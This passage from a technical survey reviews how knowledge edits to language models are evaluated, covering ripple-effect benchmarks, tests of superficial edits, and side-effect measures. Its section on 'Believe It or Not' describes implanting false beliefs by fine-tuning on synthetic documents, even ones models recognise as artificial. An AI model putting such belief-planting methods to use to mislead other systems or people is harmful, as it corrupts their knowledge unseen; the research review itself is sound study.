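If $S$ uses teacher forcing, it inflates generalisation in the same way as edit success.

Some rewordings come from templates. A person writes a few phrasings for each relation, such as "Who was the spouse of ...?", and a program inserts the subject. Back-translation needs no handwritten phrasings, but the result may differ from the original by only a word or two. A language model can produce more varied rewordings, as GPT-4 did for QAEdit, but someone has to check that the meaning hasn't changed. Accounts of where a dataset's rewordings came from sometimes conflict. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) describes those in ZsRE as written by people, whereas De Cao and colleagues produced them by back-translation.

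The generalisation score depends on how much the rewordings differ from the edit prompt. QAEdit has one rewording for the Grete Stern edit, "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?", which is very close to the original. Suppose a tester adds "Grete Stern's husband was" and "Which Argentine photographer did the Bauhaus-trained Grete Stern marry?", and the edited model gets only the last one wrong. The score would be 100% on QAEdit's rewording and 67% on all three.

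The design of some editors makes them sensitive to wording. ROME ties its edit to the internal state the model typically has at the end of the subject's name, and different text before the name changes that state. In the Mirage study, even an instruction placed before the unchanged question could lower ROME's score.

A good generalisation score on one dataset does not guarantee a good score on another. In *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edited whole passages into models and measured how much of each passage the models could reproduce. With the original question, the editor FT-M on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 99.9 and 100.0 out of 100 on two datasets. With a reworded question, it scored 78.3 on one and 28.4 on the other. The datasets differ in their passages as well as their rewordings, so wording may not explain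 the whole gap.

### Which other answers should change

Rewordings of the edited question don't test whether an edit changes the related facts it should and leaves others unchanged. For example, when an edit changes Grete Stern's husband from Man Ray to Horacio Coppola, the answer to "Who was Horacio Coppola's wife?" should become Grete Stern, and the birthplace of Grete Stern's husband should change from Philadelphia to Buenos Aires. Her own birthplace and her mother should stay the same.

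In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) present RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests an edit's "ripple effect", their term for the other facts that must change with it. They illustrate its six tests with an edit that gives the musician Prince an additional, fictitious sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Test | Question after the edit | Expected answer |
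|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince, because being siblings is mutual |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's new sibling? | Nicholas Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe, because Prince founded the label |
| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Rogers Nelson? | Nicholas Carminowe, because this is another name for Prince |
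| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have besides Nicholas Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

The two compositionality tests combine the edited fact with one unedited fact. Suppose the edit changes $(e, r, o)$ to $(e, r, o^*)$. A Compositionality I question follows the edited relation from $e$ to $o^*$, and its answer is a fact about $o^*$. A Compositionality II question starts at another subject, follows a known relation to $e$, and then follows the edited relation to $o^*$. Questions that need several edits at once, as in the MQuAKE dataset, are harder.

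Relation specificity covers a gap in CounterFact, whose neighbourhood prompts ask only about other subjects.

Cohen and colleagues took their facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as subject, relation and object. They chose 54 relations, wrote a phrasing for each, and listed which relations depend on which. For example, changing someone's mother should also change their siblings, aunts and uncles. There are 5,000 edits according to the abstract, but the paper's breakdown adds up to 4,000: 2,000 real facts recently entered in Wikidata, 1,000 false facts about randomly chosen subjects, and 1,000 false facts about subjects with popular Wikipedia pages. On average, each edit has between 19 and 27 questions.

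They scored only edits that had succeeded, and only questions for which the original model had the necessary knowledge. Before asking about a person's new siblings, for example, they checked that the model could name the new mother's children. A low score therefore shows that the model failed to combine facts it knew, or lost some of them. For recent facts, this filtering left only 29% of the questions for GPT-2 XL and 55% for GPT-3. Because the filter also depends on which edits succeed, two editors may be scored on somewhat different questions.

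### Results on RippleEdits in 2023

Cohen and colleagues tested MEND, ROME and MEMIT on open models from GPT-2 XL to GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters. They also tried a plain in-context baseline, which leaves the weights alone and puts a sentence before the question: "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. The model then wrote up to 20 tokens, and an answer counted as correct if the expected name appeared anywhere in them. These are the percentages for LLaMA with 7 billion parameters:

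| Test | ROME, recent facts | In-context, recent facts | ROME, popular subjects | In-context, popular subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 16.7 | 59.6 | 22.0 | 57.2 |
| Compositionality I | 47.8 | 74.8 | 37.4 | 85.1 |
| Compositionality II | 50.0 | 85.0 | 16.2 | 67.6 |
| Subject aliasing | 93.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Preservation | 97.6 | 99.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Relation specificity | 59.3 | 77.9 | 20.6 | 78.0 |
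| Average | 60.8 | 82.8 | 49.4 | 81.3 |

Aliasing and preservation were easy tests here, and they raised ROME's averages. On the other four tests, ROME averaged 43% for recent facts and 24% for popular subjects, compared with 74% and 72% for the in-context baseline. The most worrying score is 20.6% for relation specificity. After an edit to one fact about a well-known subject, the model correctly answered only about a fifth of the tested questions about that subject's other properties, although it had answered them correctly before.

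Averaged over all three groups of edits, the baseline beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA and 12 points on GPT-NeoX, although ROME scored slightly higher on GPT-NeoX for recent facts (71.4% against 69.9%). The baseline also worked on GPT-3, whose weights Cohen and colleagues could not access, averaging between 78% and 90%. They left the baseline out for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J because too few edits and questions passed the filter. Its advantage therefore depended on the model being able to use a fact given in the prompt. This fits Mitchell and colleagues' poor result in 2022 with prompting on T5-large. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores don't show how prompting compares with newer editors on current models.

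Cohen and colleagues also sorted 200 wrong answers for each of several combinations of model and method. When ROME failed on LLaMA, the model gave the old answer in 20.5% of cases, a wrong or irrelevant answer in 34.5%, and something like "unknown" or "a mystery" in 45%. With the in-context baseline, 71% of the failures were of this last kind. The benchmark counts such answers as errors, but a user would usually prefer "unknown" to a false name.

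### When the right consequence is undefined

For some questions about an edit's consequences, "unknown" may be the best answer. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase and colleagues (2024) argued that the right consequences of a counterfactual edit are often undefined. A false statement would be true in many imaginable worlds, and the edit request doesn't specify one.

One edit in RippleEdits changes Bill Gates's wife to Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina, a sixteenth-century Italian noblewoman whom a program picked at random from the database. Since marriage is mutual, her husband should now be Bill Gates. But the edit doesn't determine whether he lived in the sixteenth century or she lived in the twentieth, or whether his children are now hers.

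Cohen and colleagues' own examples have the same problem. They say that moving Rome from Italy to France would change the language spoken in Rome, but if the border had moved last year, most Romans would still speak Italian. They also treat siblings inconsistently. One of their logical rules is that siblings have the same mother, so making Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince should also change Prince's mother to Carminowe's. Yet in their example of relation specificity, Prince's mother should stay the same. Neither answer follows logically, because the two could be half-siblings or Carminowe's mother could change instead.

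Their quality check would not have caught this. They inspected 200 questions and found all of them sound, but they checked only that the answer was the right type of thing, such as a person for a sibling question, and not whether it followed from the edit. They concede that it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect.

One reply is to test only facts that the edit logically entails. This works well for mutual relations and aliases, where the edit alone settles the answer. But most consequences also depend on other facts. If an edit makes Nicholas Carminowe Prince's sibling, the profession of Prince's sibling is Carminowe's current one only if the edit leaves it unchanged. A tester can adopt the convention that every fact stays fixed unless the edit contradicts it, which gives the compositionality questions definite answers. The convention still doesn't settle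 who Prince's mother is, because the siblings should now share a mother and either Prince's or Carminowe's could change.

Restricting tests this way also leaves out consequences that are only probable. Cohen and colleagues use the example of Lionel Messi moving from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami. He would very likely, though not necessarily, move to the United States, and a user would want an updated model to get his country of residence right.

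When an edit reflects a real change, testers can look up what happened, so they can check probable consequences too. The recent facts in RippleEdits are real changes, though Wikidata may be incomplete or out of date. ROME's score for logical generalisation on LLaMA was 16.7% for recent facts and 54.3% for false facts about random subjects. If undefined consequences were the main reason for low scores, we would expect lower scores for the false facts. Undefined consequences are still a good reason to distrust individual questions about counterfactual edits, but they don't explain away ROME's poor results.

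### Portability and later benchmarks

Later benchmarks often report a portability score. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) define portability broadly, as the influence of an edit on facts related to the edited one, and benchmarks test it in different ways. In their own benchmark, DocTER, portability covers reasoning from the edited fact and answering in another language, such as answering a question in Chinese after an edit in English. Two editors with the same portability score on different benchmarks may therefore have been tested on quite different things. The term "ripple effect" is also ambiguous. Cohen and colleagues use it for changes that ought to happen, but *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* uses it mainly for unwanted side effects. *UniEdit* (2025) tests consequences over a wider range of subjects by sampling chains of connected facts around each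 edit from a knowledge graph covering 25 domains.

In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) examined whether it matters how general the edited knowledge is. They had GPT-4o arrange facts from four subjects into hierarchies, with broad concepts at the root and specific applications at the leaves. For the DNA double helix, a root question is about what it is, and a leaf question is about how it affected forensic science. All questions are multiple choice with four options. The table gives accuracy with MEND after 1,000 and then 10,000 training examples. Luo and colleagues don't name the model they used for these scores.

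| Subject | Root | Intermediate | Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 38.9 → 20.3 | 35.1 → 18.7 | 46.2 → 40.5 |
| Economics | 41.3 → 30.2 | 45.7 → 28.3 | 54.1 → 53.2 |
| Physics | 28.7 → 15.2 | 25.4 → 13.4 | 27.7 → 30.3 |
| History | 12.6 → 6.1 | 12.8 → 5.7 | 15.3 → 14.8 |

Edits at the leaves held up much better when the number of examples grew. But history never reaches the 25% that random guessing would score.

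The pattern is harder to find in the main experiments, which used AlphaEdit on 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters. With 10,000 biology examples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 12.5% at the root, 20.8% at the intermediate level and 16.7% at the leaves. These scores are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests that each test had only 24 questions. Near 25% accuracy, a test of that size has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so the differences between levels could easily be due to chance.

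Luo and colleagues also conclude that editing "over-spreads", meaning that it changes related facts it should leave alone. Their evidence is weak because they estimate over-spreading as one minus the accuracy on questions that connect the edited fact to related ones. Suppose an edit changes the capital of France to Lyon, and the model still answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of the country where Bordeaux lies. The edit has spread too little, but the wrong answer counts as over-spreading. They are also inconsistent about where the problem is worst, naming higher levels of the hierarchy in one place and lower levels in another.

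### Edits given as passages

New information usually arrives as text, but most editors need it converted into a subject, a relation and an object. DocTER tests editors without that step. Wu, Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT write news-style articles around false facts from CounterFact, such as Lyon being twinned with Manila, and gave the editors the articles instead of the bare facts. Even the best approach, which placed the information in the prompt, had an edit success about 10 points lower than with the facts already extracted.

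A passage may also contain several new facts, all of which the model should learn. Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with five editors and three kinds of question. The original question asks for the whole passage, the reworded question asks for it in different words, and single-fact questions ask about one detail each. They scored the first two by ROUGE-L recall, roughly the share of the passage's words that appear in the output in the same order. For single facts, the table gives the hit rate, which measures how often the answer contains the complete key phrase. These results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one of the three datasets, UnFine-UnKE:

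| Editor | Original question | Reworded question | Single-fact questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA (fine-tuning through small added matrices) | 100.0 | 96.5 | 43.8 |
| COIN*, simplified (fine-tuning that discourages reliance on context) | 100.0 | 96.5 | 36.7 |
| FT-M | 100.0 | 96.6 | 34.8 |
| μKE (locate-then-edit for passages) | 97.5 | 90.9 | 19.6 |
| UnKE (locate-then-edit for passages) | 89.7 | 82.1 | 16.7 |

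The columns use different measures, so the drop is only approximate, but a model that can recite the passage perfectly still fails on more than half of the questions about its contents. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned a passage in which Henry Feilden joined the local council at 25. When asked his age at the election, it answered 35.

Recall was worse for facts late in the passage. Wu, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to teacher forcing in the training loss, which means the last sentence is predicted with the whole passage before it as context. Its loss starts out low, which leaves the editor little to correct, even though the model would not produce the fact without that context. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the loss before editing did fall towards the end of the passages, and it still fell when they shuffled the sentences. The shuffling rules out that later sentences are inherently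 easier to predict, but not that the later questions are about harder details, which could also lower recall.

Their remedy, FOVEATED, randomly shifts the position information attached to earlier sentences during editing, so that the model relies less on those sentences. On the dataset in the table, it raised LoRA's hit rate from 43.8 to 56.8 and UnKE's from 16.7 to 25.6. The hit rate rose about as much for facts late in the passage as for earlier ones, so it still declined with position.

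Reciting a passage and recalling its facts were also partly separate abilities. For μKE on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, FOVEATED writes the individual sentences first and the whole passage second. Without the second stage, the score for reciting the passage fell from 99.9 to 40.1, but the hit rate on single facts fell only from 24.2 to 21.4.

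## Testing whether the new fact has replaced the old one

An edited model can answer the edited question and its rewordings correctly and still use the old fact when the task changes. Suppose an edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edit may have replaced the fact, or it may only have made the word "English" more likely after her name. In both cases the model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", so edit success doesn't show which change occurred.

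Researchers have designed several tests on which the two should differ. Applied to the Darrieux edit, they look like this:

| Test | What the tester asks | Answer from a shortcut | Answer after a real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" | English | Any other language |
| Fact-checking | Is it true or false that her mother tongue is English? | False | True |
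| Choice | Is her mother tongue French or English? | French | English |
| Added context | The edited question, after text that mentions French | French | English |
| Written reasoning | The edited question, with reasoning before the answer | Reasoning that rejects English | Reasoning that relies on English |

### Negating the question

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They made 2,000 edits on each of four datasets, in batches of 100.

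They varied both the edit and the test prompt. An edit could assert that Darrieux's mother language "is English" or that it "is not English", and the prompt could end in "is" or "is not". In all four combinations they counted how often the model's output exactly matched "English". The count should be high when the edit and the prompt agree, and close to zero when they differ. These are the percentages for MEMIT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

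| Dataset | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 |
| WikiCounterFact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 |

The model fails because it completes both the ordinary sentence and its negation with "English". That would be a correct completion of the negated sentence if the model still held the old fact. Liu and colleagues propose subtracting the score on the opposite prompt from the score on the ordinary one, which leaves MEMIT with 28.8 points on CounterFact and 8.5 on ZsRE.

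They conclude that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets, but their results for WikiCounterFact don't support this. On Llama, the edited answer appeared on only 4% to 8% of that dataset's negated prompts with every editor. They describe these scores as higher than those on the other datasets, although the scores are much lower, and they don't explain the difference. Edits that denied a fact still did badly on WikiCounterFact, since the models went on to assert the fact in 34% to 56% of cases.

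The design of these editors may explain why "not" has so little effect. Like ROME, they write the new value at the last token of the subject's name. A language model processes text from left to right, so its internal state at the end of "Danielle Darrieux" is the same whether "is" or "is not" follows. The edit therefore makes the same change in both sentences, and only later processing could take the "not" into account. Liu and colleagues argue that the editing objective does not encourage this, because it specifies when to output "English" but not when to avoid it.

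Liu and colleagues don't report how the unedited models complete the negated prompts, so their scores show that the edited models are unreliable on these prompts but not how much of the problem comes from editing. If the original Llama model often completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French", it was ignoring "not" before any edit. The same weakness could explain the last column of the table, because a model that ignores "not" would also treat a denial as an assertion during editing.

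### Asking for a verdict or a choice

Fact-checking questions can test an edit without negation. Liu and colleagues gave the edited model a statement containing the new answer, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", and told it to reply only "True" or "False". An edit that only makes the word "English" more likely doesn't help the model answer correctly, because "English" isn't one of the permitted replies.

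After editing with MEMIT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct accepted 64.6% of the edited statements from CounterFact and 32.8% of those from MQuAKE, although edit success was 98.2% and 96.7%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, also edited with MEMIT, accepted 37.3% and 14.9%. The drop was common, but it did not occur with AlphaEdit on Llama for WikiCounterFact, where edit success was 65.4% and the fact-checking score was 65.8%.

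In scoring, Liu and colleagues left out statements on which the original model gave no verdict, and statements it called true both before and after the edit. The score is therefore mostly the share of "false" verdicts that the edit changed to "true". MEMIT changed nearly two thirds of them for CounterFact on Llama, which suggests that many edits do more than promote one word. The edited model may instead just say "True" more often. Statements with a third answer, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is German", would help check this, since they should stay false.

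*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* uses a multiple-choice test instead. For each of 1,000 questions from ZsRE, the edited model chooses between its original answer and the new one, sometimes with "uncertain" as a third option. When asked which fictional universe Superman belongs to, the original model answered "New Gods", and the edit target was "DC Universe". If the edited model writes "DC Universe" when it answers freely but selects "New Gods" from the list, the study calls this surface compliance.

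The study compares AlphaEdit with two newer editors, RLEdit, which uses reinforcement learning, and UltraEdit, which needs no training of its own. These are the percentages for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Model | Teacher forcing | Free generation, exact match | LLM judge | New answer chosen from the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.7 | 18.1 | 34.0 | 33.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
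| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 58.9 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 37.3 |

AlphaEdit largely passes, while RLEdit and UltraEdit hardly change the model's choices. According to the study's text, the model chooses the new answer less often after editing with either of these two than before, but the study's table of choices puts both slightly above the unedited model. Such small differences mean little, because other wordings and orderings of the options gave the unedited model a score between 38% and 41% instead of 33.7%, a larger shift than UltraEdit's gain.

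Probabilities can also mislead. The study measures how strongly an edited model prefers the new answer when it answers freely:

$$\Delta_{\text{edit}} = \log p(y^{\text{new}} \mid x) - \log p(y^{\text{old}} \mid x)$$

After editing with RLEdit, the log-probability of the new answer exceeds that of the old one by 8.17 on average. The new answer is therefore typically thousands of times more probable ($e^{8.17} \approx 3{,}500$), but when the two are listed side by side, the model chooses the new one only 41.9% of the time.

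A multiple-choice test measures what the model has stored only indirectly, because the list puts both answers into the prompt and the model must connect its answer to a letter. Even the unedited model chose the new answer for a third of the questions, although it had given a different one when it answered freely. The test is most useful when its results are compared with free answers to the same questions.

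The same study edited the 1,000 questions three times, first with the correct answers, then with false ones, then with the correct ones again. With AlphaEdit, the model chose that round's answer in 79.4%, 56.6% and 56.8% of cases. With RLEdit, the figures were 41.9%, 8.4% and 27.8%. Restoring the correct answers therefore worked less well than inserting them the first time. The study attributes this to permanent residues of earlier edits, but three rounds can't show that the residues are permanent. AlphaEdit's design may also contribute, because in sequential editing it adds earlier edits to the knowledge it protects, which could make a new edit to the same subject harder.

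### Context that brings the old answer back

The old answer can also return when the edited question is worded the same but follows other text. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if this happens even though the model gives the new answer to the question alone. They used three kinds of preceding text: background information about the old answer, repetition of its name, and a question that mentions the old fact.

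Their main measure, OM, is the share of cases in which the edited model's output matches the old answer. If $f'$ is the edited model, $a_i$ the added text and $x_i$ the question, then

$$\text{OM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f'(a_i \oplus x_i) = y_i^{\text{old}}\big]$$

where $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. A lower score is better. A looser measure, OP, counts the cases in which the old answer is merely more probable than the new one. The table gives OM as a percentage for background text and edits from CounterFact:

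| Editor | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55.0 | 56.0 | 59.5 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 | 34.5 | 74.2 |
| PMET | 70.3 | 47.6 | 75.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 53.6 | 72.6 |

Without the added text, all of these edits had an edit success of about 95% or more on the probability comparison. The other kinds of added text also brought back the old answer, but how often depended on the model. When the added text was a question about the old fact, AlphaEdit's OM was 34.5% on the Llama model and 55.4% on the larger Qwen model.

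These percentages cover only cases in which at least one editor had already failed, so a random sample of edits would probably give lower figures. To build the dataset, Xie and colleagues edited a model with ROME and kept the cases in which the old answer returned, then did the same with MEMIT and MEND and combined the results. The final set drawn from CounterFact contains 1,011 cases, but they don't report how many they tried.

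The selection should have disadvantaged ROME and MEMIT more than AlphaEdit, which wasn't used in it, so it is unlikely to explain AlphaEdit's higher OM on the Llama model. But the results don't identify one editor as the most robust, because the rankings differ between models. MEMIT did best of the four on the smaller Qwen model and second worst on the larger one.

Xie and colleagues also looked for the source of the old answer inside the edited model. They ran the model once on the plain question and once with the added text, then copied internal states from the second run into the first. Copying the state at the last token of the prompt made the old answer more probable than the new one, but only when they did this in the later layers. They then used the logit lens, which decodes an intermediate state as if it were the model's final one. They found that certain attention heads, which carry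 information from one token to another, were writing the old answer into that last position.

Switching these heads off had a moderate effect. In the Llama model edited with ROME, the average probability of the old answer when the prompt included the added text fell from 57.2% to 35.6%, while that of the new answer rose only from 16.5% to 20.7%. Xie and colleagues interpret the heads as carriers of the original knowledge, but the added text usually contains the old answer, and attention heads can copy words from earlier in a prompt. The experiment shows that the heads help to bring the old answer back, but not whether they retrieve a stored fact or copy a word from the prompt.

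### When the written reasoning rejects the edit

Some newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. Teacher forcing supplies the tokens of the answer, so the model never produces this reasoning during the test. *CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the score can then be misleading for edited models that answer questions about images. In one example, the image shows the central library of UNAM, a university in Mexico, and the edit identifies it as Brasenose College, Oxford. Under teacher forcing, the edit scores almost perfectly. When the model generates freely, it identifies the Mexican library in its reasoning, rejects the edited fact and gives the original answer. Huang and colleagues call this spurious success.

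Their alternative measure, grounded success, requires the model to give the right answer and to base it on the edited fact in its reasoning. Gemini-2.5-Flash judges the responses. They separate normal cases from conflict cases, in which the image contradicts the edit. In one conflict case, a film poster reads "Apollo 13", but the edited fact is that the film is *Primary Colors*. On 200 edits to Vision-R1, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, grounded success was 5.5 to 99 percentage points lower than teacher-forced accuracy, depending on the editor and the kind of case.

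The next table gives grounded success when the question comes with a different photograph of the same subject. The first number is for normal cases and the second for conflict cases. All three models have 7 billion parameters, but only Vision-R1 was built to write out its reasoning.

| Editor | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | Vision-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 98.6 → 91.8 | 79.8 → 45.3 | 68.7 → 22.4 |
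| LoRA | 90.3 → 85.1 | 92.4 → 86.9 | 73.4 → 43.2 |
| IKE (prompting) | 99.7 → 92.3 | 23.7 → 6.1 | 57.2 → 10.8 |

Huang and colleagues attribute the lower scores on Vision-R1 partly to its ability to generate reasoning that contradicts the edit. But prompting worked even less well on Qwen2.5-VL, which they describe as having no built-in reasoning of this kind. A model can therefore favor the image over the edit without written reasoning, though such reasoning lets a tester see that the model rejected the edit.

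Some low scores don't involve a rejection. After edits with fine-tuning, LoRA or WISE, none of Vision-R1's answers had a properly marked reasoning section. With WISE, 68% of its outputs were repetitive or garbled. Broken output probably explains much of WISE's 99-point gap.

The measure is also hard to interpret. A correct answer gets no credit unless its reasoning refers to the edited fact, although a model that had fully absorbed the fact might state the answer without justification. LLaVA-1.5 writes no reasoning yet scores up to 99.7%, so the judge must be applying the rule more loosely to some models than to others.

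Huang and colleagues also use the name CRANE for the editor they propose. It retrieves the relevant edit, places it in the prompt, and relies on a version of Qwen2.5-VL that they trained to follow such edits. In conflict cases, the training rewards reasoning that acknowledges the image but still follows the edit. CRANE reaches 96.9% grounded success in conflict cases and 90.5% in normal ones. These scores show that a model can be trained to follow an edit over the image, but they are not evidence that the edited fact has become part of the model's own knowledge.

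### When a model may rightly doubt an edit

Some of these tests may require more than an editor is meant to do. An edit is meant to change the model's answer to a question, not to make the model ignore a poster or a passage that contradicts the new answer. Outside a test, most users would want a model to read "Apollo 13" on a poster and say so.

The objection works well against CRANE's conflict cases but not its normal ones, where the image is compatible with the edit and fine-tuned Vision-R1 still fails on nearly a third of the questions. It also applies to part of *The Model Agreed, But Didn’t Learn*, which found that a passage supporting the old answer reduced the share of new answers chosen after AlphaEdit from 79.4% to 5.9%. This drop doesn't by itself show that the edit was superficial, because contradictory passages also overrode original knowledge. In the unedited model, a passage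 supporting the new answer raised that answer's share from 33.7% to 88.5%, although the study had kept only questions on which the model's original answer seemed firm. Editing does seem to make models somewhat more sensitive to such passages, however. On questions that showed surface compliance, passages supporting either answer shifted the edited models' choices more than the unedited model's.

The objection is weaker against the background texts that Xie and colleagues used. In one of their cases, an edit moves a television network's headquarters from Toronto to London, and the added text describes Toronto's population. A well-informed person who had just read that text would still say London, because it gives no reason to think the headquarters are in Toronto. It is still unknown how often such irrelevant text would change a model's answer about an unedited fact.

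In the negation, fact-checking and choice tests, nothing in the prompt contradicts the edit. But most CounterFact edits are false, so a model could still reject them because they conflict with other things it has learned, such as where Darrieux grew up. This explanation largely fails for the ZsRE choice test, where the new answers are correct. After editing with RLEdit or UltraEdit, the model still chose the old, wrong answer or declined to choose in more than half the cases.

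### Depth of belief and internal probes

A model that had really adopted a fact would use it in related reasoning, keep it when challenged, and represent it internally much as it represents other facts. *Believe It or Not* (2025) uses these three properties to measure how deeply a model believes an implanted fact, and compares prompting, direct weight edits, and fine-tuning on synthetic documents. For the fine-tuning, a language model writes many documents that treat the new fact as true, and the target model trains on them. These documents present the fact in many settings, whereas an ordinary edit request states it once.

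Linear probes test the third property. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state. A researcher first collects the states $h$ that the model produces on statements already known to be true or false, then fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$q = \sigma(w^{T}h + b)$$

is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The function $\sigma$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The researcher then applies the same probe to the implanted fact. If an edit only makes "English" more likely after Darrieux's name, the probe may still give a low value for the statement that English is her mother tongue. If the model has come to treat the statement as true, the value should resemble those for facts it learned in ordinary training.

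By these tests, prompting and direct weight edits failed to implant facts deeply. Training on synthetic documents often implanted facts that behaved much like genuine knowledge, but it was less successful with facts that contradict basic knowledge about the world. Those facts remained fragile when challenged, and probes could distinguish them from the model's genuine knowledge. A fact therefore seems harder to implant when it conflicts with more of the model's other knowledge.

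A probe may detect how familiar a statement is rather than whether the model treats it as true, because it finds whatever feature best separates the true and false statements it was fitted on. Training on hundreds of documents would make a false statement more familiar too. Probe results are more convincing when the model's answers under challenge agree with them.

*Believe It or Not* tested whether models discount training documents that they can recognise as artificial, by asking models to rate how synthetic the documents looked. The original Llama model rated the documents on most topics as highly synthetic, often nearly as much as documents that opened with an explicit warning that they were synthetic. Training on them still changed its beliefs, and the trained models rated documents about their own implanted facts as more realistic than the original model had.

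Rewriting the documents to look more natural barely changed the original Llama model's ratings, and Claude 4 Sonnet rated the rewritten versions as more likely to be synthetic. Being able to identify a document as artificial therefore didn't stop a model from adopting the document's claims during training.

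## Measuring change on unrelated questions

An edit can change answers to unrelated questions without changing accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues edited T5-small, a small question-answering model, so that it named Andrés Manuel López Obrador as president of Mexico. When asked for the country's vice president, the original model answered "Yadier Benjamin Ramos" and the edited model gave López Obrador's name again. Mexico has no vice president, so both answers are wrong, and counting correct answers would not reveal the change.

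Researchers mostly use five measures of how an edit changes a model's output on unrelated questions. Some compare the edited model's output with a fixed answer and others compare it with the original model's output, so they can give different results for the same edit.

### Five measures and one worked case

Let $f_0$ be the original model and $f_e$ the edited one. Given a question $x$, they assign probabilities $p_0(w \mid x)$ and $p_e(w \mid x)$, respectively, to a possible next token $w$. Let $U$ be a set of questions outside the edit's scope.

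Mitchell and colleagues measure drawdown as a fall in accuracy or, for models that continue a text, as a rise in perplexity:

$$\text{DD}_{\text{acc}} = \text{Acc}(f_0) - \text{Acc}(f_e), \qquad \text{DD}_{\text{ppl}} = \text{PPL}(f_e) - \text{PPL}(f_0)$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens of a real text, where $p$ is the probability the model gives each token. A model that gives every token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Drawdown can be measured as the loss of accuracy itself, but De Cao and colleagues divided that loss by the original accuracy. A fall from 25% to 20% is therefore a drawdown of 0.05 by the first definition and 0.2 by the second.

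Accuracy against a reference answer uses only the edited model. If $y_x$ is the dataset's answer to question $x$, and $S$ is exact match or token match under teacher forcing, then

$$A_{\text{ref}} = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{x \in U} S(x, y_x)$$

The comparison of old and new answers is CounterFact's check on neighbouring subjects. If $N$ is the set of neighbourhood prompts, then

$$A_{\text{comp}} = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} \mathbb{1}\big[\,p_e(y^{\text{old}} \mid x) > p_e(y^{\text{new}} \mid x)\,\big]$$

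Meng and colleagues call this the neighbourhood score. They also report the neighbourhood magnitude, which is the average difference between the two probabilities.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution over next tokens before and after the edit. It is zero only when the two are identical:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_0 \,\|\, p_e) = \sum_{w} p_0(w \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_0(w \mid x)}{p_e(w \mid x)}$$

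Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the original model's $k$ most probable tokens that are still among the top $k$ after the edit. If $T_k$ is the set of top tokens, then

$$O_k = \frac{|T_k(p_0) \cap T_k(p_e)|}{k}$$

Take the Darrieux edit again, from French to English, and suppose a tester asks about the native language of Montesquieu, which should remain French. Suppose also that the model considers only three answers. The edit moves the probabilities of French, English and Latin from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.35, 0.25). The KL divergence is

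$$0.6\log\tfrac{0.6}{0.4} + 0.3\log\tfrac{0.3}{0.35} + 0.1\log\tfrac{0.1}{0.25} \approx 0.243 - 0.046 - 0.092 = 0.105$$

in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit | Change detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against "French" | Correct | Correct | None |
| Old answer against new | 0.6 > 0.3 | 0.4 > 0.35 | None |
| Top-1 overlap | French | French | None |
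| Neighbourhood magnitude | 0.30 | 0.05 | Down 0.25 |
| Perplexity on "French" | 1.67 | 2.50 | Up 0.83 |
| KL divergence | | | 0.105 nats |

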